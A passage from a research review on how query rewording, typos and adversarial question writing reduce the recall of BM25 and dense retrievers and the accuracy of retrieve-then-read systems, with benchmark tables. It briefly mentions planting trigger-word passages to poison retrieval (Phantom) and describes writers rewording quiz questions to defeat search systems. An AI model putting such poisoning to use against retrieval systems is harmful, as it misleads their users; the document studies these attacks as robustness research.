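The figures from Perçin and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that keyword retrievers withstand typos better than dense ones. At the higher typo rate, the text-only index lost a slightly smaller share of its recall than the dense retrievers on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions it lost a larger share, 52 percent against 47 percent for both dense retrievers. It lost fewer points there, 18.8 against 30.2 for BGE-base and 27.7 for Contriever, because its recall was much lower to begin with.

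On BioASQ the text-only index lost more recall in both absolute and relative terms, dropping 15.4 points against 8.2 and 9.8, or 34 percent against 23 and 28. The pattern was the same at the lower typo rate on all three datasets. The index with titles stayed close to the dense retrievers throughout.

The loss in points measures the additional gold passages missed as a share of all gold passages, while the relative loss measures the share of successful retrievals that is lost. Both measures are valid, so anyone claiming that BM25 is more robust to typos should specify which one they mean. On BioASQ, BM25 is not more robust by either measure.

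The losses for ambiguity are harder to interpret because GPT-4o was told to make the questions unclear, for instance by replacing "rapper" with "artist". A retriever that then returns passages about painters has not made a mistake. Perçin and colleagues checked the rewrites automatically for fluency and for vector similarity to the original questions, whereas Penha and colleagues read theirs. Typos are less likely to change the meaning, although people can also struggle to understand a question with a quarter of its words misspelt.

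Returning more passages did not remove the effect, and on Natural Questions the accuracy of the final answers largely followed the changes in recall.

### Rewriting until the words stop matching

The largest loss of recall comes from a test in which questions were repeatedly rewritten until few of their words matched the passage that answered them. In *FORMBENCH*, Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026) built a search benchmark from US patents on formulations, which are mixtures such as paints, adhesives and medicines. For each source passage, they found two passages from other patents that mention some of the same substances and processes. They gave all three to the language model Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a question that only the source passage answers. A second model screened the questions, leaving 55,352. Four formulation scientists who had not worked on the benchmark ranked the source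 passage first in 93 percent of 72 judgements.

The questions come with two collections of about a million passages each. One mixes the source passages with random passages from formulation patents, so the source passage for a question about coatings competes with passages about food emulsifiers. The other mixes the source passages with near-miss passages from the same branch of chemistry and the rest of each source patent.

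Before any rewording, BM25 reached an nDCG@10 of 0.467 on the 5,459 test questions in the random collection and 0.375 in the near-miss collection. Its recall@100 differed much less, at 0.865 and 0.837. The near-miss passages mostly pushed the right passage lower within the first hundred results. A reader that takes only the top five or ten passages would miss it more often in the near-miss collection.

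For the rewording test, GPT-4o rewrote 1,500 of the questions, and the retrievers searched the near-miss collection. Venugopal and colleagues tracked the rewriting with an IDF-weighted overlap, the share of a question's vocabulary that also occurs in the source passage, with rare words counting for more. At the first level of rewording, GPT-4o rewrote each question once. At the next two levels, it tried to reduce the overlap to at most 75 percent and then at most 50 percent of its original value, in up to three rounds.

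| Retriever | Original | One rewrite | Overlap cut to 75% | Overlap cut to 50% | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.3765 | 0.2937 | 0.1348 | 0.0853 | 77% |
| Nomic | 0.1533 | 0.1424 | 0.0963 | 0.0734 | 52% |
| GTE-large | 0.2109 | 0.1918 | 0.1436 | 0.1166 | 45% |
| Qwen3-Embed | 0.2381 | 0.2203 | 0.1550 | 0.1229 | 48% |
| Nomic, trained on the benchmark | 0.3803 | 0.3498 | 0.2414 | 0.1933 | 49% |
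| GTE-large, trained on the benchmark | 0.3691 | 0.3380 | 0.2570 | 0.2107 | 43% |
| Qwen3-Embed, trained on the benchmark | 0.4149 | 0.3721 | 0.2665 | 0.2161 | 48% |
| OpenAI-3-large | 0.0089 | 0.0091 | 0.0065 | 0.0060 | 33% |

BM25 lost 77 percent of its score and fell from third to sixth place. The other retrievers in the table, all dense, lost between 43 and 52 percent, except for OpenAI's model, which found almost nothing even with the original questions.

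The overlap figures show why BM25 lost so much. Average overlap with the source passage fell from 0.687 to 0.264, and overlap with the closer of the two similar passages fell from 0.282 to 0.127. The gap between them shrank by two thirds, from 0.405 to 0.137. This gap is a crude version of the score margin that ignores repetition and passage length.

The single rewrite is probably the best guide to ordinary rephrasing. It lowered BM25's score by 22 percent and the scores of the six working dense retrievers by 7 to 10 percent. At the later levels, a steep fall for BM25 is partly built into the test, because the rewriting deliberately lowers a quantity very close to the one that BM25 adds up.

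Repeated rewriting can also lose information. Venugopal and colleagues state that nobody has yet checked independently whether the rewritten questions keep their meaning, so some of the drop in recall may come from changes in meaning rather than from the retrievers. They attribute the dense retrievers' similar drops to the rewritten questions themselves, and BM25's additional drop to its reliance on exact words. This division is rough, because dense retrievers may also benefit from shared words.

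Claude wrote each question with the source passage in its prompt. It was told not to quote the passage directly, but the average overlap was still 0.687. Someone who has never read the patent would probably use fewer of its words, so BM25's original score of 0.3765 is likely too high for that person's questions. This would also exaggerate the fall in the score.

Overlap matters even when the questions are unmodified. BM25 scored 0.192 on the quarter of questions with the lowest overlap and 0.508 on the quarter with the highest, although the low-overlap questions may also be harder in other ways.

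The rewording test reports nDCG@10, not recall, so part of the loss could come from passages that slipped from first place to fifth, where a reader model that takes ten passages would still receive them. But the scores do give a minimum for the drop in recall. With one relevant passage per question, a question scores between 0.289 (rank 10) and 1 (rank 1) if that passage is in the first ten results, and 0 otherwise. The average of 0.0853 after rewording therefore means that at most 29.5 percent of the questions had their source passage in the first ten. With the original wording, at least 37.7 percent did. Recall@10 thus fell by at least 8 points, and probably by much more.

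### Rewrites by people

Two studies from 2026 used human rewriters. In *What the Query Remembers*, Zouak, Mani and colleagues tested searches for half-remembered classical Arabic poems in a collection of 4,687. Each query had one correct poem, so recall@5 is the share of queries that returned it in the first five results.

In 80 of the queries, at least three consecutive words came from the poem. BM25 found the poem for all 80, which Zouak and colleagues say was almost guaranteed because they had selected these queries for their shared words. One of the researchers then replaced the quoted words in 79 of these queries by hand, keeping each query's intent, proper names and approximate length. On those 79, BM25's recall@5 fell from 100 to 64.6 percent. The recall@5 of Qwen3-8B, the strongest dense retriever on the full set of original queries, fell from 86.1 to 67.1 percent.

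The study also tested the reverse on another 164 queries, which quoted no such phrase. BM25 found the right poem for 62.2 percent of them, and for all 164 after the researchers added half a verse from that poem to each query.

A person controlled the meaning of the rewritten queries, so BM25's losses in other tests are less likely to come only from careless machine rewriting. However, one dense retriever, gte, lost more than BM25, falling from 78.5 to 40.5 percent on the 79 rewritten queries. Searches for half-remembered verse also depend on quotation far more than most questions do, so the size of the loss may differ in other collections.

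*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) compared people's rewrites of questions with machine-made ones. Twelve people wrote two new versions of each of 600 questions from six datasets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Their versions were much shorter than the machine-made ones and often left out cues from the original questions. Their wording was also less predictable, as measured with a language model.

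Machine-made tests may therefore be unrepresentative, because they pad questions, while these people tended to shorten them. Shortening can delete the rare word that helps BM25 identify the gold passage, whereas padding can add words that favour a rival passage.

Jang and colleagues found that people's rewrites of questions lowered the accuracy of answers, in some cases about as much as spelling errors did. Their main experiments used BM25 within systems that control when to search and with what words, so the results don't show how much recall BM25 would lose if the rewrites were used directly as queries. The rewriters also worked from an existing question, and someone who starts from a need for information might choose different words.

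### Averages and the worst wording

An average over rewrites doesn't show whether the same passages are missed every time. With the text-only BM25 index, padded HotpotQA questions had an average recall@5 of 44.7 percent over five versions of each question. BM25 may have retrieved the same 44.7 percent of gold passages for all five versions and never retrieved the rest, or each gold passage may have been missed for at least one version. In the second case, the choice of words could cause any gold passage to be missed. The other tests of BM25 don't distinguish these cases either, because they used a single rewrite per program or per level.

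Most of the score changes that Penha and colleagues measured were losses, but paraphrases and changes in naturality improved the results for some queries. Always picking the best version of each query would raise nDCG@10 by 0.08 on TREC-DL-2019 and 0.06 on ANTIQUE. An average loss close to zero can therefore result from large gains for some users and large losses for others.

A single typo can also remove every relevant result from the top 10. When Penha and colleagues changed "what is theraderm used for" to "what is thrraderm used for", the nDCG@10 of BM25's results, reordered by BERT, fell from 1 to 0. "Theraderm" is the query's only rare word and the only one that identifies the product.

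Typo programs choose words at random, so their averages mix cases like this one with harmless typos in words such as "used". A person who wants the search to fail can misspell "Cannes" every time. In the festival collection, a typo in a randomly chosen content word reduces the Cannes passage's lead over the Venice passage by 0.106 on average, less than a quarter of the reduction caused by a typo in "Cannes".

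## What happens when questions are written to defeat a keyword retriever?

Typo programs and paraphrasers change a question without checking whether the search still works. The resulting query variations show how well a retriever handles different wordings of the same request. An adversarial question is one that people can answer but that somebody wrote or selected because a system fails on it. The query variation "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" becomes adversarial if someone puts it in a test because BM25 ranks the Lions passage first. Adversarial tests therefore show which answerable questions a system can't handle, but their scores are a poor guide to how often ordinary users get bad results.

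Researchers obtain adversarial questions by selecting existing ones that a system gets wrong, by letting a program edit questions until the system fails, or by asking people to write new ones while they watch the system's output.

An attacker who can add documents to the collection can plant a passage for the retriever to find and leave the question unchanged, as in *Phantom* (2024). The simplest passages tested there repeated a trigger word such as "xbox" and never reached a dense retriever's top five. This result may not hold for BM25, because it scores matching words directly.

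### Filtering: the ARC Challenge set

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests, most with four options, and ran two simple programs on all of them. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set.

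One program was a keyword retriever. For each option, it sent the question and the option together to Elasticsearch, a search engine built on Lucene, which searched a web collection of 50 billion tokens. It then took the score of the best sentence that shared at least one content word with the question and one with the option, and chose the option with the highest score. The other program measured how often words from the question and the option occur near each other, compared with what chance would predict:

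PMI(x, y) = log(p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)))

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur within the same ten-word window, and p(x) × p(y) is what that probability would be if x and y occurred independently. The program averaged this value over all pairs of words and short phrases.

"Which property of air does a barometer measure?" went into the Easy Set because the web collection contains sentences such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer". "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" went into the Challenge Set. The answer is luster, but the collection has no sentence resembling "A mineral's luster can be determined just by looking at it", and "mineral" occurs unusually often near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

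Guessing scores 25.02 percent on the Challenge test questions. The two filtering programs scored 1 and 2 percent, but only because the set was built from questions they got wrong. A fairer test of keyword retrieval ran the same search program on a different collection, 14 million sentences about science, and it scored 20.26 percent, still no better than guessing. The best of the other systems that Clark and colleagues tried scored 27.11 percent, which is within the 2.5-point margin of error, while most of them scored between 55 and 65 percent on the Easy Set.

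The second collection mentioned relevant knowledge for about 95 percent of a sample of Challenge questions. Clark and colleagues blame the search method rather than a lack of information, because it favours sentences that resemble the whole question over sentences that each match a part of it and together explain the answer. Nearly all the other systems began with the same kind of search and so worked from its results. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, also found that simple retrieval returned irrelevant sentences even though the collection often held enough supporting text.

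However, this filter selects questions that were answered wrongly, and a missed passage is only one cause of wrong answers. *Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models* (2018) traced about half of the wrong answers on a subset of the Challenge Set to the knowledge base and the retrieval step. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) used GPT-4o to estimate that 31 percent of Challenge questions are hard to answer without seeing all the options together, such as a question about which of several animals has the greatest mass. The search program scored each option separately, so it would probably fail on many of these questions however they were worded.

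Language models have since nearly solved the set. Borchmann found that part of its apparent difficulty came from testing models the same way, one option at a time. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64 percent that way and 93 percent when given all the options at once. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 98 and 95 out of 100 Challenge questions correctly. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes ARC as a simpler dataset on which language models score close together. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks no longer separate the best models, and that this is more common among older benchmarks.

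None of this means keyword retrieval has improved, because a language model can answer a school science question from its training. The 2018 search program, run on its original collection, would still get almost every Challenge question wrong.

### Automatic editing

A program can search for edits to a question that harm retrieval. This is easy with a keyword retriever, since anyone with the index can calculate the worst edit word by word. It is much harder to make sure that people can still answer the edited question.

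Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, tried a neural paraphraser on quiz questions. It could not handle whole paragraphs, so they gave it only the shortest sentence of each question. Six of the 200 paraphrases kept all the original information, including one that changed "employed" to "hired". One of the failures turned a request to name Percy Shelley's elegy on the death of John Keats into a garbled sentence about an elegy on the death of Shelley.

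Language models paraphrase far better than that program did. Venugopal and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite patent questions repeatedly, which comes close to an automatic attack. However, GPT-4o was rewriting to reduce word overlap, regardless of whether the search failed.

### People writing against a search engine

Since the paraphraser had failed, it made sense to have people write the questions. Wallace and colleagues used Quizbowl, a competition between school and university teams in the United States. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues about one answer, usually a well-known person, place, work or event. The clues go from hard to easy, and players can interrupt the reading as soon as they know the answer.

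Quiz questions that are difficult for people can be easy for a search engine. An early clue to *Madama Butterfly* may be the name of an aria, "Un Bel Di", which few players recognise but any keyword index can match. The word "martensite" occurs only in questions about steel. Terms like these have a very high IDF, and one can be enough to retrieve the right answer.

The system under attack used Elasticsearch to match the question against text about each possible answer, and returned the answer with the best match. Writers saw its top five answers beside their draft, updated as they typed. If the right answer came first, the interface showed how early in the question the system had reached it. It also highlighted the words that had produced the match. In a second round, writers could instead attack a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads the words in order and picks an answer from a fixed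 list. For the RNN, the interface highlighted the words that most influenced its prediction.

The 115 writers came from the Quizbowl community, and the best questions won prizes. They wrote 1,213 questions, 807 against the keyword system and 406 against the network. The set includes some questions that never beat the system they targeted, because writers could submit them anyway. One writer repeatedly replaced highlighted words in a question about the politician Huey Long, but the network kept answering correctly.

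One worked example, a question about Johannes Brahms, shows the method:

1. The draft begins with Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed the composer the pieces behind the *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The system answers "Brahms" before the end of the sentence.
2. The writer sees that Pohl's name occurs on the Wikipedia page about Brahms and replaces it with a description, the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The new sentence also gives the theme's name, "Chorale St. Antoni", and mentions that Ignaz Pleyel may have written it. The system now answers "Chopin".
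3. The next sentence says that the composer turned the theme into the *Variations* during a summer in Tutzing. The system recognises the words "Variations on a Theme" and is right again.
4. The writer gives the title in German, "Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn", and the system fails.

Step 2 removes a rare name and adds others that may favour rival composers. Under the scoring formula, this combination makes the correct composer much harder to retrieve. Step 4 gets around the usual problem that titles have no synonyms. Neither change makes the question harder for a knowledgeable player.

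In another question, about conic sections, the highlighted words were "ellipse" and "parabola". The writer replaced the phrase containing them with a formula describing the cone, which included pi and r squared, and the system switched its answer to "sphere".

### Were the questions fair?

Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 of the new questions with 60 from a national high-school championship and read them to experienced players. The players answered 89.7 percent of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2 percent of the regular ones, a difference that could be chance with so few questions (p = 0.16). They also answered the adversarial questions earlier, with 41.6 percent of the question still unread, compared with 28.3 percent for the regular ones (p = 0.0047). The players therefore found the adversarial questions no harder, and perhaps easier.

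Computers did much worse on these questions. Those written against the keyword system in the first round also lowered the accuracy of the RNN and of a deep averaging network, which averages the vectors of a question's words and ignores their order. The writers never saw that network's output, yet its accuracy on complete questions fell from 54.1 to 32.4 percent.

A system from the company Studio Ousia combined neural networks, keyword search and a database of facts. It had beaten an expert team by 475 points to 200 on regular questions, but it lost to a comparable team by 300 to 30 in a live match on 40 questions written to defeat the keyword system.

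### What the writers did

Wallace and colleagues read the editing history of 100 randomly chosen questions and sorted the tricks into six kinds. Some questions used more than one kind, so the percentages for the six kinds add up to 116.

| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | "Self-inflicted method of death" replaces "taking of one's own life" |
| Novel clue | 26% | Critics' views of the play *The Little Foxes*, found in no earlier question |
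| Several steps of reasoning | 25% | The man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech (Lincoln) |
| Combining known clues | 15% | The man who died at the Battle of the Thames (Tecumseh) |
| Misleading answer type | 7% | A clue about appearing in a film, when the answer is President Clinton |
| Logic or arithmetic | 5% | The number of Spartans at Thermopylae plus 150 |

Paraphrasing a question to defeat a keyword system deliberately creates vocabulary mismatch, and Wallace and colleagues write that it made the system useless. The sample also includes questions written against the neural network, so the 38 percent is not the share of keyword failures caused by paraphrase.

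In the Lincoln and Tecumseh questions, the words closely match text about something else, so synonyms would not have fixed either one. "I Have a Dream" matches text about Martin Luther King, and the Tecumseh question drew the answer "Battle of Tippecanoe".

Writers said in interviews that the display was most useful for showing which clues earlier questions had overused. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a standard clue for the Congress of Vienna until the system recognised it at once.

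### Why the damage went one way

Questions written against the keyword system also hurt the neural models, as did those written against the RNN, but the RNN questions left the keyword system largely unaffected.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that the keyword system depends on specific words, while the RNN is more sensitive to phrasing. As evidence, they counted how many named entities in each set of questions also occur in training questions with the same answer. The share is 46 percent for regular questions, 44 percent for questions written against the RNN, and 35 percent for questions written against the keyword system. Writers attacking the keyword system removed some of these familiar names, which the neural models had also learned to associate with answers. Writers attacking the RNN kept most of them, so the keyword system could still use them.

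This fits the scoring formula. Adversarial questions share slightly more of their single words with the training questions (40 percent) than regular questions do (37 percent), so the writers did not simply use fewer shared words. That count gives "composer" and "Pohl" equal weight, whereas IDF gives the name far more.

The part about phrasing is weaker. The averaging network ignores word order, so a change in word order alone can't affect it, yet it also struggled with the questions written against the RNN. Another observation in the same study explains this better. The RNN recognised a question about Tiananmen Square from the words "World Economic Herald", but no longer did so after the writer added an unfamiliar clue about "the history of shaving", a joke about a poster of Communist leaders with less and less facial hair. Added words change the input that a neural model turns into a single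 prediction. In a keyword score, added words that match nothing leave the other words' contributions unchanged, although an added word can still raise a competing document's score, as "Venice" did in the festival collection.

No one has directly tested either explanation. Putting the names back into the questions, or removing them from those written against the RNN, would show how much the names matter, but Wallace and colleagues report only the counts. Question length may also matter. The adversarial questions average 107 words and 9.1 names, against 134 words and 12.5 names in regular ones. Multiplying the name counts by the overlap rates gives roughly 3.5 familiar names per adversarial question and 5.8 per regular one, so adversarial questions have fewer familiar names both because they are shorter and because a smaller share of their names is familiar. The two groups also had different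 answers and, at least in part, different writers.

### From a quiz system to a retriever with a reader

The keyword system in these experiments returned the answer whose text matched best, without passing any text to a reader model. Its failures are therefore only indirect evidence about retrieve-then-read systems, and they could overstate or understate how often those systems would fail.

A reader model might still answer some of the questions correctly. It usually receives several passages, so it can succeed when the right one ranks second or fifth, which counted as a failure here. It can also find the answer in a passage about something else. A passage about either battle might well mention Tecumseh, and a reader model could extract his name, while the quiz system could only return the battle.

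A Quizbowl question contains nine names and several sentences of clues that a search engine can match. But an ordinary question has perhaps ten words and one name, so replacing that name with a description can remove most of the useful matches.

Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, came closer to attacking a full retrieve-then-read system. Their interface showed writers Wikipedia sentences that a TF-IDF retriever and DPR, a dense retriever, had found and a reader model had sorted by relevance. It also showed answers from two language models, one of which, T5, worked without retrieval. The instructions were to revise the question if the right answer appeared at the top of the retrieval results.

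The writers produced 399 short questions, and 184 of them were used in a contest between people and machines. The system using DPR answered about 3 percent correctly and ChatGPT 34 percent, and both failed on 65 percent. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber infer that questions aimed at retrievers also defeat a language model. This may be true, but the writers were also watching T5, and the comparison includes no ordinary questions to show how ChatGPT would have done without an attack. There is also no separate accuracy figure for TF-IDF.

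Many of the questions were hard for people too. A statistical analysis of the answers classed 39 percent of the questions as hard only for machines, 36 percent as hard for both, 13 percent as hard only for people and 11 percent as easy for both. Only the first group clearly meets the definition of an adversarial question. Some writers relied on vague questions, such as "What 1987 hit song contains a line that rhymes with ketchup?" The intended answer was "Never Gonna Give You Up", but many songs would fit. Practice in writing for people helped, as 57 percent of the questions by trivia experts were acceptable, compared with 38 percent of those by college students.

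People writing questions to defeat a keyword retriever are especially tempted to be vague, because deleting the names is the quickest way to make the search fail. But this often leaves a question that nobody can answer. The writer of the Brahms question avoided this by replacing the name with an equally specific description.

### Do adversarial questions stay adversarial?

A question that beats the systems of one year may be easy for those of the next. Sung, Gor and colleagues, in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore to track this. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers. The probability of a right answer is

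p = σ(γ × (β − θ))

where β is the test-taker's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If skill equals difficulty, p is one half. The parameter γ measures how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled test-takers. An ambiguous question has a γ near zero, because skill hardly helps with it.

AdvScore combines three quantities for each question:

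AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is the probability that a typical above-average person answers correctly minus the same probability for a typical above-average model. The discount δ grows as the most skilled people differ more in their chances of answering correctly, which may be a sign of a badly posed question. The bonus κ is larger for questions that separate skill levels well. Sung and colleagues define it through an integral that simplifies to κ = 1 − e^(−γ). A dataset's score is the average over its questions, and a positive score means the set still favours people.

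The AdvScore evaluation covers four datasets, using 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten models. TrickMe comes from Wallace and colleagues, and AdvQA has 182 questions from the 2023 writing contest. FM2 contains claims to check against Wikipedia, and Bamboogle contains questions that require two facts.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin μ | Discount δ | Bonus κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
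| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

TrickMe had the highest score of the four datasets in 2020, but its score fell sharply by 2024 as stronger models joined the comparison. By then, a skilled person was only about nine percentage points more likely than a skilled model to answer one of its questions correctly. AdvQA's score fell the least. One of its questions asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter of BRICS. People answered "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia".

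The trend is plausible, but its 2020 starting point is unreliable because it was calculated from only one model, DPR. The comparison between datasets also depends on who answered, since AdvQA's human answers came from expert quiz teams as well as crowd workers, while Bamboogle's came only from crowd workers. This difference would tend to widen AdvQA's margin. The newest models tested are from 2024, and the much stronger ones released since then have probably narrowed the gaps further.

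As with ARC, a falling AdvScore is not evidence about keyword retrieval, because none of the ten models is a keyword retriever. With a fixed index and formula, a keyword retriever gives the same ranking every year, so the Brahms question would still defeat the original Elasticsearch system even if every current language model could answer it from memory.

### Later sets that target the search step

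Some newer test sets make keyword search difficult without having anyone test the questions against a system. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) uses questions that a language model wrote from evidence in Wikipedia articles. A filter removed questions that shared long runs of words with the evidence, and a paraphrasing step reworded the rest. The paper treats BM25's low hit rate on these questions as proof that the filter and the paraphrasing worked. The low rate is some evidence of this, but not proof, because BM25 could also miss by ranking a similar passage from the same article first.

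Another way to make retrieval harder is to keep the questions and choose difficult documents. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) took the top results of BM25 and a dense retriever for each target question. A language model then kept those on the same subject as a gold document but with the wrong version, date or decision. This produced 326 near-miss documents, called traps. They test whether a system can tell similar documents apart, whereas the Quizbowl writers tested whether it could find the right text at all.

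*Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* used QASPER for comparison, a collection of questions that people wrote about research papers, with no filter against shared words. BM25 ranked a correct passage first for only 22.7 percent of them, an even lower rate than for the filtered and paraphrased Wikipedia questions.

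## How much of a system's error comes from the retriever?

A language model can answer correctly without the gold passage and incorrectly with it, so a fall in recall does not translate one for one into wrong answers. Let R be the share of questions for which the retriever finds the evidence. Then

accuracy = R × a1 + (1 − R) × a0

where a1 is the reader's accuracy on the questions whose evidence it receives, and a0 is its accuracy on the rest.

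If R is 0.80, a1 is 0.75 and a0 is 0.20, accuracy is 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64. If rewording lowers R to 0.60, accuracy falls to 0.45 + 0.08 = 0.53. Accuracy falls by only 11 points when R falls by 20 because each question that loses its evidence reduces the number of right answers by an average of a1 − a0 = 0.55.

When a0 is zero, accuracy can't exceed R, even with a perfect reader. This is true of a reader that can only copy text from its passages, and nearly true of a language model asked about private records. In this case, the same fall in R would take accuracy from 0.60 to 0.45. If the model knows many of the answers from training, with a0 at 0.60, accuracy would fall only from 0.72 to 0.69. A test on well-known facts can therefore make a retriever's errors seem minor when they would seriously reduce accuracy on a company's own files.

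Rewording also changes the reader's input, because the prompt contains the question. If the new wording also lowers a1 to 0.70 and a0 to 0.15, accuracy falls to 0.48. Retrieval accounts for 0.11 of the total loss of 0.16, and the reader accounts for 0.05.

The formula is true by definition, but a1 and a0 are averages over two groups of questions, and a change in retrieval moves questions between them. If the newly missed questions are about obscure people, a0 may fall even though the reader hasn't changed. a0 is also not the same as closed-book accuracy, because wrong passages can mislead a reader.

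### Two early systems

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) tested DrQA on 10,570 SQuAD questions, which people wrote while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph. DrQA's reader produced the exact answer to 69.5 percent of the questions when given that paragraph and 49.4 percent when given the whole article. When the TF-IDF retriever chose five articles from about five million, the figure was 27.1 percent, although the answer string occurred in those articles for 77.8 percent of the questions.

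The TF-IDF retriever accounts for at most about half of the drop from 69.5 to 27.1, although *Open-Domain Question Answering with Pre-Constructed Question Spaces* (2020) attributes the drop largely to it. About 20 of the 42 points are lost when the reader is given the right article, with no retriever involved. The retriever's misses can explain at most the other 22, and only about 11 if all the string matches behind the 77.8 percent are genuine (22.2 percent of 49.4). The true figure is probably in between, because some of the matches must be accidental.

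Chen and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the questions. A question like "Who chaired the jury?" is clear when read with a paragraph about one festival but ambiguous without it. This ambiguity hurts both the retriever and the reader.

Yang and colleagues' BERTserini answered the same questions with BM25 and a stronger reader, BERT. Neither system's reader could produce text that was not in its passages, so accuracy when the passages lack the answer (a0) is zero, and accuracy when they contain it (a1) is exact match divided by the hit rate.

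| System and unit of text | Number read | Answer string found (%) | Exact match (%) | Exact match when found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA, articles | 5 | 77.8 | 27.1 | 35 |
| BERTserini, articles | 5 | 63.1 | 19.1 | 30 |
| BERTserini, sentences | 78 | 67.5 | 34.0 | 50 |
| BERTserini, paragraphs | 29 | 75.0 | 36.6 | 49 |
| BERTserini, paragraphs | 100 | 85.8 | 38.6 | 45 |

Switching from five articles to 29 paragraphs nearly doubled the exact-match score, although both contain about the same amount of text. The higher hit rate explains only about 4 of the 17.5 points gained. The rest came from a higher a1, probably because the paragraphs contained fewer irrelevant sentences.

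When BERTserini retrieved 100 paragraphs instead of 29, the share of questions with the answer in at least one paragraph rose by 10.8 points, but exact match rose by only 2. With 100 paragraphs, the system got 61.4 percent of the questions wrong, made up of 14.2 percent where no paragraph contained the answer and 47.2 percent where at least one did. Yang and colleagues concluded that retrieval was not the bottleneck. The largest loss came from questions where BERT picked out the right answer in some paragraph but the system scored a different answer higher. These figures make the retriever look better than it was, because some paragraphs contained the answer string only by accident. The public chatbot read only ten paragraphs, to save time.

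### Rewording and the complete system

Perçin and colleagues tested their reworded questions on complete systems, giving the top five passages from each retriever to three readers of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. They also tested the readers on the same questions in the closed-book and oracle settings.

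Typos greatly lowered accuracy in the closed-book setting, but it mostly recovered when the gold passages were in the prompt, especially at the lower typo rate. Ambiguity lowered accuracy in both settings. Padding had little effect on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but caused large drops on BioASQ's biomedical questions, even with the gold passages in the prompt. Padding can therefore lower a1 as well as R, at least for specialised questions and readers of this size.

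To find out which component drove the losses, Perçin and colleagues compared each reworded question with its original. They measured the changes in recall@5, the reader's closed-book and oracle scores, and the complete system's score. They then calculated how strongly the changes in recall and in the reader's scores each correlated with the change in the system's score. Their main results are for the dense retriever BGE-base, but the appendix has figures for BM25. The table averages the correlations over the three readers and uses the text-only BM25 index.

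| Dataset and retriever | System's score correlated with | Redundant words | Formal tone | Ambiguity | Typos, 10% | Typos, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BM25 | recall@5 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | oracle score | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | recall@5 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | oracle score | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
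| BioASQ, BGE-base | recall@5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| BioASQ, BGE-base | oracle score | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

On Natural Questions, answer quality tracks retriever performance for every kind of rewording. On BioASQ with BGE-base, it tracks reader performance for padding, formal tone and ambiguity, and retriever performance for typos. With BM25 on the same questions, the retriever and reader matter about equally for padding and ambiguity, and the retriever matters more for the rest. This difference is consistent with the recall results, since padding reduced BGE-base's recall much less than BM25's and so left little retrieval loss to affect the answers. A diagnosis based on a dense retriever can therefore understate how much of the error comes from BM25.

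All these correlations are modest. A coefficient of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. One reason is that the model can still answer correctly without a gold passage if another passage contains the answer or the model can produce it from its training. With BGE-base, recall@5 on the original BioASQ questions was only 36 percent, yet Llama answered 61 percent of them correctly, compared with 71 percent in the oracle setting. Many BioASQ questions have several gold passages, and one may be enough. A correlation also measures only whether two changes tend to occur on the same questions, not how many points of accuracy the system loses because of each component.

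### Replacing passages at random

Removing evidence while leaving the question unchanged isolates the effect of retrieval. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with 500 SQuAD questions, a dense retriever and a small reader, FLAN-T5-base. Each retrieved passage had a 10, 20 or 30 percent chance of being replaced with a random one. The study measured answer quality with F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

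| Chance of replacement | Share of questions with a passage from the right source | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.548 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.485 |
| 30% | 0.561 | 0.442 |

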